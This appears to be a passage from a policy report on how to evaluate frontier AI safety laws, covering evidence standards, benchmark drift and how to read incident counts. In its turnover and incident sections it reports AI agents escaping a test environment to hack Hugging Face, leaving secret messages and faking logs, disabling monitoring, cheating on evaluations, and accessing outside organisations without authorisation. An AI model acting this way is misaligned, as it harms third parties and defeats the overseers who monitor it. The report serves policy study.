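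### Who should have to prove what

If years without a catastrophe cannot show whether rules are needed or whether they work, lawmakers have to decide without that evidence. People disagree about whether supporters of a rule should first have to show that the danger is real.

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argue in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence for the risks, because a major law based on a poor understanding of them may do more harm than good. Such a law could slow useful research or make companies spend their safety budgets on the wrong danger. The 17 researchers also want studies to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. They wrote during the debate over SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill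 that Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Casper and colleagues, Newsom and several members of Congress objected that the bill dealt with future risks that nobody had observed.

The clearest evidence of a catastrophic risk is a catastrophe, so a strict enough standard of evidence would delay the law until the event it was meant to prevent. Casper and colleagues argue that other evidence is biased because the companies hold much of it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an engineer's worried email may later help somebody sue. Unless the law requires companies to record dangers, some of the evidence that lawmakers are waiting for will never exist.

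Casper and his co-authors compare calls for more evidence on AI with those the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used to delay regulation. They point out that five of the 17 researchers had industry affiliations that their paper did not disclose, although a later version said some authors had unlisted affiliations. Such interests should be disclosed, but they do not make the argument wrong. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect. By the 1960s the tobacco industry was disputing studies of large numbers of smokers who had died, whereas neither side in the AI debate yet has comparable evidence about catastrophes.

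Tokson argues for precaution when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and nobody can calculate the odds. He says lawmakers should then follow a "maximin" strategy, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. If the worst result of having a rule is wasted money, and the worst result of not having one is thousands of deaths, lawmakers following maximin would choose the rule without having to agree on a probability. State Senator Josh Becker made a more intuitive version of the argument in October 2026, when he proposed requiring large developers to spend a set share of their research on safety. He asked whether people would board an aeroplane with a 10 percent chance of crashing (KALW, *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, 2026).

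Most people wouldn't, but the question assumes the figure that the other side disputes. Maximin also depends partly on disputed estimates. People can imagine a catastrophe from almost any technology, so Tokson limits the argument to "nontrivial" risks to keep it from justifying every ban, and deciding which risks are nontrivial means estimating them. Maximin also assumes that the rule would reduce the danger. Precaution can therefore be a good reason to adopt a rule under uncertainty, but it cannot help an evaluator find out whether the rule works.

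Robust decision making needs fewer assumptions. It tests a policy against hundreds of plausible futures to see where the policy fails, instead of preparing for one forecast or one worst case (Mengesha, 2026, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*). Mengesha argues that policies built on a single forecast lead either to deadlock, because people cannot agree on the forecast, or to overconfidence. An evaluator could use the method to find weaknesses in an AI law before a catastrophe happens, although the results would depend on which futures the evaluator included.

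Casper and colleagues favor laws that produce the missing evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that ignorance about a risk can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation, but is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner. They list 15 process measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

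The distinction helps with a dispute over which models a law should cover. Bommasani and colleagues object that the computing thresholds in the rules of the time had no solid evidence behind them, and SB 53 uses the same type of threshold. A badly chosen threshold could do serious damage if the law banned every model above it, but if the law only requires a report, the main harm is that some companies file unnecessary paperwork.

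Developers may still object that 15 sets of paperwork are a burden, and that the information will lead to stricter laws later. Casper and his co-authors answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily, and that if the information persuades lawmakers to go further, that is how evidence-based policy should work. The second answer is convincing only if the information is good. Companies that write their own reports can comply without revealing much, so the proposal also calls for outside assessors and for courts that can compare one developer's documents with another's.

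The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also support greater transparency, a possible register of capable models and reporting of harmful events. Their proposed blueprint would set out in advance which policy should follow if particular capabilities or harms appeared, so that people who disagree about how likely these are could still agree on the response. Casper and his co-authors find the accompanying milestones too vague to use. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, an interview about a later paper, Bommasani says policy can speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it does not paralyse lawmakers. Singer and colleagues make a similar case for SB 53 in their Carnegie report.

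The remaining dispute is about when there is enough evidence for substantive limits. Newsom recommended some in November 2026 without waiting for a catastrophe. Random Lengths News reports that his recommendations would let the state order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Alondra Nelson, one of the experts who advised on them, had signed the 2024 statement in favor of a high standard of evidence.

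The strongest objection to relying on process rules alone is that gathering evidence first takes time. If Christiano's estimate of a 4 percent risk within a year is about right, people would be exposed to a large danger during the several years officials spent collecting reports. The delay would do little harm if the sceptics are right, and it could spare the industry a mistaken ban.

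## Rapid model turnover and before-and-after comparisons

The simplest way to evaluate a safety law is to compare outcomes before and after it took effect. When a town lowers a speed limit, most of the same cars are still on its roads a year later, so a fall in crashes is some evidence that the limit helped. Companies replace frontier AI models within months, so an evaluator who compares 2025 with 2027 will be comparing different models, and the newer ones will be far more capable regardless of the law.

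### How often the leading model changes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and from then until June 2026 the lead changed 17 times. The median leader held the lead for about seven weeks.

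That slightly overstates the turnover, because Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even if the increase isn't statistically significant. It also counts a change when a company's new model overtakes one of its own. But companies have kept releasing new models. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174 points, five more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). By 18 November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google had released three new models (TecAdmin, *November 2026 AI Models*, 2026).

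OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out three weeks before SB 53 took effect, scored about 155. The top score therefore rose by about 19 points in the law's first 11 months, more than twice the difference between the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Evaluations take much longer than seven weeks. HSE first planned to evaluate its offshore rules only after they had been fully in force for two years, and the Aberdeen study of gas leaks covered 17 years. At the pace Epoch measured, the leading AI model would change about 15 times in two years.

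### How a rule that works can look like a failure

Suppose testers measure a hazard by counting how many harmful tasks they can get the best available model to complete in a week. The number starts at 100 and doubles every four months as models improve. A new rule then immediately cuts it to half of what it would otherwise have been.

| Time since the rule took effect | Hazard without the rule | Hazard with the rule | Before-and-after result |
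|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 141 | 71 | 29 percent lower |
| 4 months | 200 | 100 | No change |
| 12 months | 800 | 400 | Four times higher |

After a year, the measured hazard is four times higher, even though the rule has worked as intended. An evaluator would call the rule a success after two months but find no effect after four. The rule would have to remove seven-eighths of the hazard for it to still be at 100 after a year.

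The comparison mixes two things:

measured change = growth without the rule × effect of the rule

In the example, the outcome would have been 8 without the rule, and the rule halved it to 4. An evaluator can measure the 4 but needs the 8 to work out the rule's effect. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so evaluators usually estimate it by extending the trend from before the rule.

### Uncertainty about the trend

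METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tracks a measure called the 50 percent time horizon. A model with a horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024. Time horizons measure skill at software tasks, not danger, but suppose that a hazard grows at the same rate:

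- Doubling every 131 days means growth of 2^(365/131), or about 7 times a year.
- Doubling every 89 days means growth of 2^(365/89), or about 17 times a year.

Sevenfold and 17-fold growth differ by a factor of about 2.5, which is more than the factor of 2 that the evaluator is trying to detect. If the hazard would have grown 17-fold without the rule and the rule halved it, the hazard will grow about 8.6-fold. An evaluator who expected sevenfold growth would conclude that the rule had increased the hazard by about 25 percent. Conversely, if growth would have been sevenfold and the rule did nothing, an evaluator who expected 17-fold growth would conclude that the rule had cut the hazard by 60 percent.

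The growth rate remains uncertain even if an evaluator chooses one of the two fits. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 131-day estimate runs from 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to about 11-fold to 5-fold growth a year. Part of that range reflects METR's choice of tasks, so an evaluator who used the same tasks throughout would face somewhat less uncertainty.

Waiting longer makes the problem worse because the gap between the two fits grows, reaching a factor of 2 after about nine months and a factor of 6 after two years. Data from after the rule's start date don't help to settle the trend, since they include the rule's effect. In the first two months, the fits differ by only about 16 percent, so a sudden halving would stand out. But few rules work that quickly, and companies that prepare early, as offshore operators did, make some improvements before the start date.

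A trend can also change for reasons unrelated to any law. Epoch AI found that its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If a safety law had taken effect that April, an evaluator who used the old trend to predict what would have happened without the law might have blamed the law for dangers that came from a technical advance.

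### When the tests change

AI testers often replace their tests because models become too capable for the old ones. If the tests change partway through a before-and-after comparison, evaluators can't tell how much of the difference in results is due to the new tests.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved its tests to different software. Its estimated horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, although neither model had changed. The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023, which had been 165 days on the old tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Both changes were improvements, but if an evaluator compared a "before" figure from 2025 with an "after" figure from 2026, the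 difference would partly reflect the changes in METR's methods.

The scoring rules can matter even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted such attempts:

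| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. An evaluator comparing the two models could therefore find either no progress in over four months or a more than 20-fold increase.

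Results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember between steps. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. With its reasoning effort set to "none," it still scored 96.7 percent in the second harness, far above its best score in the standard one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar, earlier finding with GPT-5.6 Sol.

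Journalists soon compared results from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, so the improvement was about eightfold rather than nearly 13-fold.

ARC Prize now plans to publish results from both harnesses. This is sensible because the standard harness allows a fair comparison between models, while the other better shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. Evaluators interested in misuse need results from the developer's harness too, since criminals will use whatever works best.

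### Re-running old models

An evaluator who introduces a new test can also give it to older models, so that the results being compared come from the same test. OpenAI did this with a test it built after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. The test measured how often a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

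OpenAI reported these figures itself and built the test around a failure it already knew about, so Astra may do less well on problems nobody has seen yet. The result also cannot show whether the improvement came from a law, embarrassment over the break-in or ordinary technical progress. But because both scores come from the same test, the difference between them is much more informative than a difference between scores from separate tests.

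The method is slow. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks. Testing the 17 models that led Epoch's index one at a time would take at least four to eight months.

Lack of access to old models is a bigger obstacle than time. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. TecAdmin lists the retirement date of Claude Fable 5.2 as "not before 9 November 2027." Anthropic could withdraw it seven weeks before the Illinois framework and audit duties begin, and researchers would lose one of the models they most need for a baseline. A law could require developers to keep old models available for research, but developers would then have to protect those models from theft for longer. They would also need to preserve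 the filters and monitoring around each model, or evaluators would be testing something the public never used.

Retesting a preserved model can make the earlier period look worse than it was, because testers get better at drawing out what a model can do, as OpenAI's two settings showed. For example, researchers who run a 2026 model with 2028 tools may find dangerous abilities that nobody could have used in 2026.

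### Holding back a fixed set of tasks

Another remedy is to test every model on the same set of tasks and keep the tasks secret so that developers cannot train on them. About 85 percent of METR's tasks are already private. When METR left out the public ones, most models' horizons changed by no more than about 10 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to a little over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR attributes the drop to the model doing unusually well on a few of them. Secrecy would not prevent this, because a small set of tasks can always happen to suit one model.

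A fixed set of tasks also stops working when models can do nearly everything in it. METR doubled its number of tasks of eight hours or longer in January 2026, but its February progress report described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026). The set has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR regards any horizon estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

Longer tasks would help, but they would have to be very long. If a model has a horizon of 12 hours today and the horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, it would reach about 4,000 hours in three years, or two years of full-time work for one person. A fixed set would need tasks at least that long to still test models then. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its set that take eight hours or more, and estimated how long the rest take.

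Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, is one possible yardstick without such a ceiling. According to thezvi, in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models (models before the later training that turns them into products) over time and suggested it as a measure of progress. If the text stayed the same and remained secret, the measure could cover many generations of models. But it would miss improvements from later training and provide no information about safeguards, so it could help estimate the trend in capability but not the effect of a rule on safety.

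### Comparing models of equal capability

If growing capability distorts the comparison, an evaluator can compare two about equally capable models, one released before the law took effect and one after. For SB 53, one such pair is OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and its smaller GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, which scored 150 and 149 on Epoch's index. If GPT-5.4 mini proved much harder to misuse, the difference in general capability would not explain it.

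Such matches are only approximate because the confidence interval for each of these scores is about nine points wide, more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's new statistical method helps by giving the probability that one model is more capable than another. For example, Bogaart and her co-authors report a 72 percent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. An evaluator could choose pairs for which this probability is close to 50 percent. Models with the same overall score can still differ in hacking skill, so a study of cyber safeguards should match them on Epoch AI's separate cyber index where both have a score.

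The worst problem is that the most capable new models have no earlier equals. Claude Fable 5.2 was five points ahead of every earlier model, so no model from before SB 53 matches it. The method therefore works best for models well behind the frontier, which the law may not cover. Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about two-thirds of SB 53's threshold.

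Two equally capable models can pose different levels of danger, because danger also depends on who can use a model and at what price. In a controlled test, Epoch AI's researchers used GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download, to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Epoch AI calculates that open-weight models like this one have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. A dangerous ability can therefore spread to many more people a few months after it first appears, and a comparison of two equally capable models would not capture that spread.

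### Following developers' practices instead

Companies outlast their models, so an evaluator can track each developer's practices across releases. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR credited OpenAI with three useful practices: it did not train the model to change the reasoning it writes out before answering, which could have taught the model to hide its intentions; it monitored how its own staff used the model; and it shared incidents with METR. A researcher could check for the same practices in 2026 and 2028, even if every model had changed. These practices would not grow rapidly by default as capabilities do, doubling every few months.

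Before-and-after comparisons are the most practical way to study how a rule affects developer activity, the first link in the chain from rule to harm. The main difficulty is access, since checking how a company monitors its models requires the company's cooperation or a legal right to inspect. Companies can also revise their published frameworks, so an evaluator would have to save each version and check whether the company's practices changed along with the text.

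A practice can also become less effective without changing. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour. But METR warned that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection. Monitoring that catches most misbehaviour in 2026 might catch very little in 2028, but a survey of practices would record that the company monitors its models in both years.

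## What AI incident reports can and cannot measure

No AI catastrophe has happened, but smaller incidents have, and the new laws require developers to report some of them. Incident counts will therefore be among the first figures that supporters and critics of these laws cite. The counts are hard to interpret because they depend both on how many incidents occur and on how well people notice and report them.

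### How an incident becomes a number

An incident enters an official count only if it happens, somebody notices it, it fits the law's definition and somebody reports it:

reports = incidents × share noticed × share of those that fit the definition × share of those reported

Suppose AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) cause 100 incidents in a year. Companies notice 50 of them, 20 of those fit the definition of a reportable incident, and companies report 16. If companies then improve their monitoring and notice 75, they will file 24 reports, assuming the same shares fit the definition and get reported. The count has risen by half, although the agents' behavior hasn't changed.

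A safety law can change the number of incidents and the share reported at the same time. Suppose a law has these effects:

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 60 |
| Share reported | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| Reports | 20 | 36 |

Suppose that after a law takes effect, incidents fall by 40 percent and the share reported rises from 20 to 60 percent. Reports would then rise by 80 percent, and an evaluator who saw only the reports would think the law had failed. Reports would fall only if the share reported stayed below a third.

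Mistaking a fall in reports for a fall in incidents is more dangerous than mistaking a rise in reports for a rise in incidents, because officials may relax as the danger grows. If incidents rise from 100 to 150 while companies become more secretive and report 10 percent of them instead of 20 percent, reports fall from 20 to 15.

AI incidents can be hard to notice. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. AI systems can also interfere with the monitoring meant to detect incidents, a problem offshore regulators never had with gas leaks. OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI,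 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If models get better at disabling or suppressing monitoring, developers may notice fewer incidents even as more occur.

### What developers must report

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

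- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, if this results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour

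Only the deception clause covers events that have not yet hurt anyone or caused a catastrophe. If criminals stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, the theft alone would not be a critical safety incident. Legislators amended the bill to limit some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to a California Assembly analysis.

The European Union's definition of a "serious incident" is also based mainly on harm. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues note that the definition leaves out near misses.

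| Law | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority |
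| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | European Commission, through its AI Office |

According to Gluck, New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot delay the deadline by refusing to reach a conclusion.

A California incident report contains little that would help an evaluator. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports, through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records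 law, so outsiders will have to rely on anonymised yearly summaries.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

On 16 July, according to KQED, Hugging Face announced that an automated attacker had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was a group of its own agents, which had escaped from a test environment. Hugging Face had detected the attack and told the public about it before OpenAI did.

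On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody had been injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so only the deception clause could have applied. Arnold and Llerena thought it could be argued that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the test was not designed to elicit deception. They thought it would be hardest to show that the event demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

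Some of the evidence of deception came after Snow testified. In late August, METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case for deception but does not settle the question of catastrophic risk. The sequence also shows a weakness in the definition. Officials may need an investigation to find out whether an incident is reportable, but the report is meant to tell them that there is something to investigate.

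European officials were better informed. They said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before these became public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In OpenAI's case, this presumably means before its own announcement, not Hugging Face's.

It is disputed whether the companies had a legal duty to tell the Commission about the Hugging Face incident. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt that the Act applies, while a Commission official believes it can if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One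 of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market, which weakens the argument for an exemption.

Anthropic would have counted no incidents if it had not looked for them. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and announced on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

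Four outside security experts uncovered another case, in which thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki as a shared noticeboard from 11 May to 2 July (ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026)). The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when. SB 53 did not require a report. OpenAI filed no formal report with the Commission about a separate security incident known as "RubyGems," although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*). A count of formal reports would therefore include the wiki incident and miss RubyGems, even though officials knew about both.

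The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. Findings like these would rarely be reportable in California, because tests seldom injure anyone and the deception clause excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit.

Australia's government took much longer to learn that an AI agent had accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The access took place on 18 June, and the government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. If the government had counted June's incidents in August, it would have missed this one. SB 53 would not have required a report unless somebody was injured or the deception clause applied. Even then, the report would have gone to California, and the officials and agencies to which the state may forward reports do not include foreign governments.

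### Voluntary disclosure and the count of 80

The public learned much more about the Hugging Face break-in from voluntary disclosures than it would have from a report under SB 53. OpenAI published its own account and let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but it set the terms. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

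In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. He called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) and said the company had failed to provide detailed information about dozens of others (Lecher 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had worked extensively and transparently to understand the problem.

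Bonta's figure comes from one side of a lawsuit, and it cannot show whether OpenAI is more dangerous than its rivals. A company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes what it finds will have a higher count than an equally dangerous company that doesn't look. Arnold and Llerena warn that voluntary reporting exposes the most cooperative companies to the most scrutiny. If high counts lead to lawsuits and headlines, other developers will have a reason to search less.

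The figure of 80 also depends on what counts as one incident. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August hearing, cites about 17,600 hacking actions in the Hugging Face attack. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents on the German wiki. Each case could count as one incident or thousands. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases among the field's open problems, along with whether a recurring failure should count once or every time.

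### Public databases and the missing denominator

The best-known public figures come from Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report on the state of AI. It recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 (up 56 percent) and 362 in 2025 (up 55 percent), according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026).

The Index has taken its figures from the AI Incident Database, which defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. This is much broader than the laws' definitions, since it includes unproven allegations and covers all kinds of AI, not just frontier models. Williams and Scurrell review a range of harms from various sources, including a voice assistant telling a child to touch a coin to a live plug, police making wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and a finance employee sending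 $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with fake colleagues. A law aimed at catastrophes from frontier models could work perfectly without preventing any of these.

The database relies partly on the public to submit incidents and encourages submissions with a leaderboard of contributors. A similar monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) searches the news media. Both are likely to miss incidents that no journalist or volunteer hears about, and may record more incidents when AI is in the news.

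Williams and Scurrell call the Index's figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires few reports. They are probably right, but an undercount distorts the trend only if the share of incidents captured changes. If the database captured 10 percent of incidents every year, its count would grow at the same rate as the true number. The count grew by a factor of 2.4 from 2023 to 2025. If the share captured also grew by a factor of 2.4, the true number of incidents did not change.

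The counts also aren't adjusted for how much people use AI. Road safety researchers divide deaths by the distance people drive, because more driving means more crashes even if the roads are no more dangerous. Nobody has a comparable measure of total AI use. If AI use doubled from 2023 to 2025, the Index's figures would imply that incidents per use rose by about 21 percent, but if it tripled, they would imply a fall of about 19 percent.

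Rates can be calculated for two of the 2026 cases because the number of runs is known. Anthropic found three breached organisations in more than 140,000 runs, or about 2 per 100,000. The UK institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, or about 16 per 100. The second rate is more than 7,000 times the first, but this ratio does not measure the models' relative danger, because an unsanctioned action can be far less serious than a breach of a real organisation.

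Even Anthropic's rate depends on which runs are counted. The three breaches happened because a misconfigured test environment gave the models internet access, and runs without that access could not have produced a breach. If only 1,000 of the 140,000 runs had internet access (an invented number), the rate among runs where a breach was possible would be 3 in 1,000 instead of about 2 in 100,000. The higher rate would be more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have internet access, as many do in ordinary use.

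### Whether incidents are precursors of catastrophe

Gas leaks are a known precursor of fires offshore, but it is less clear that AI incidents lead to catastrophes in a similar way.

The Hugging Face break-in had two features that appear in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk: the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, and they evaded their developer's control. If they had attacked a power company with the same persistence, people could have been hurt. But they were trying to get the answers to a test, and Arnold and Llerena consider the incident "quite attenuated" from mass injury. Other routes to catastrophe might produce no such warning. If terrorists used a chatbot to help make a pathogen, there might be no incident to count before the attack.

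To turn a count of incidents into an estimate of risk, an evaluator needs a conversion rate:

expected catastrophes = number of precursors × share of precursors that become catastrophes

Nobody can directly measure the share of precursor incidents that become catastrophes, because no incident has become one. The rule of three gives an upper limit on that share but does not help much. If all 80 of the incidents that Bonta counted were precursors, the limit would be 3/80, or 3.75 percent. If there were really 800 incidents, it would be 3/800, or 0.375 percent. Multiplying either limit by its number of incidents gives three catastrophes over the period in which the incidents occurred. Counting more incidents does not lower this limit on the number of catastrophes, because the only evidence about catastrophes is still that there have been none.

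Evaluators therefore need separate evidence about how an incident could get worse. Nuclear engineers estimate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail after a real malfunction, and an analyst could try something similar for AI break-ins. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that escaped agents will attack a system that lives depend on, a 10 percent chance that they could then cause mass injury, and a 10 percent chance that nobody would stop them in time. Multiplying these gives a conversion rate of 0.05 percent, so 80 break-ins a year would mean one catastrophe every 25 years on average.

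These percentages are invented. To replace them with real estimates, researchers would need a fixed definition of a precursor, an estimate of how many go unreported, a detailed account of what stopped each one, and tests of whether those safeguards would work again. SB 53's short statements will not provide this information, and the terms of the METR and Redwood investigation excluded much of it. Arnold and Llerena want reports to explain how hard the test environment was to escape, how the developer detected the breach, and how long it took to regain control. Even with all this information, analysts would have to update the conversion rate for each new generation of models, since more capable agents may get past safeguards that stopped earlier ones.

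### Two readings of a rising count

A rising count may mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, or that companies are looking harder for incidents and hiding fewer of them. In their Carnegie report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents in which models exploit software flaws or enter outside databases to become more frequent and more consequential as capabilities improve. But Anthropic's three breaches entered the count in July because the company searched its records that month, not because its models suddenly became worse. Both explanations can be true at once, as in the example where the law made AI safer and also produced more reports.

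Details in incident reports can help distinguish a rise in incidents from better reporting. Serious incidents are harder to hide than minor ones, so if reports of minor incidents triple while reports of serious ones stay level, better reporting is the more likely explanation. If developers discover most incidents within days, their monitoring is probably improving, but a growing share discovered by victims or outside researchers suggests that developers are missing more.

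Evaluators can also estimate what share of incidents is reported by comparing two independent lists. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, outside researchers find 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The developers reported half of the incidents the researchers found, so they probably reported about half of all incidents, which would put the total at about 80. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and counting how many in the next catch are marked. The method gives too low a total if both lists tend to include the same conspicuous incidents, as they probably would. But if evaluators repeated it every year, they could see roughly whether a rise in reports came from more incidents or better reporting.

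Changes in the law can also sharply increase the number of reports. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI's proposed definition would cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. If legislators agree, incidents like the Hugging Face break-in will become reportable, and reports may rise sharply even if such incidents become less common. Evaluators could avoid this false increase by also applying the new definition to incidents from 2026.

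For the next year or two, a rise in incident reports to California would be better evidence that the reporting duty is working than that safety is getting worse. Few or no reports would be more worrying than a rise. In 2026 the state learned about the year's best-known AI incident from public announcements, and its law did not require anyone to report it.

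## Indicator systems in process safety, nuclear power and aviation

Refineries, nuclear power plants and airlines can go for years without a disaster, so regulators rely on indicators to judge whether they are safe. These indicators either count smaller events or check whether safeguards work. An indicator helps only if it measures the risk that people are worried about. One of BP's main indicators, its personal injury rate, did not measure the risk of an explosion like the one at its Texas City refinery in 2005.

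### The injury rate at Texas City

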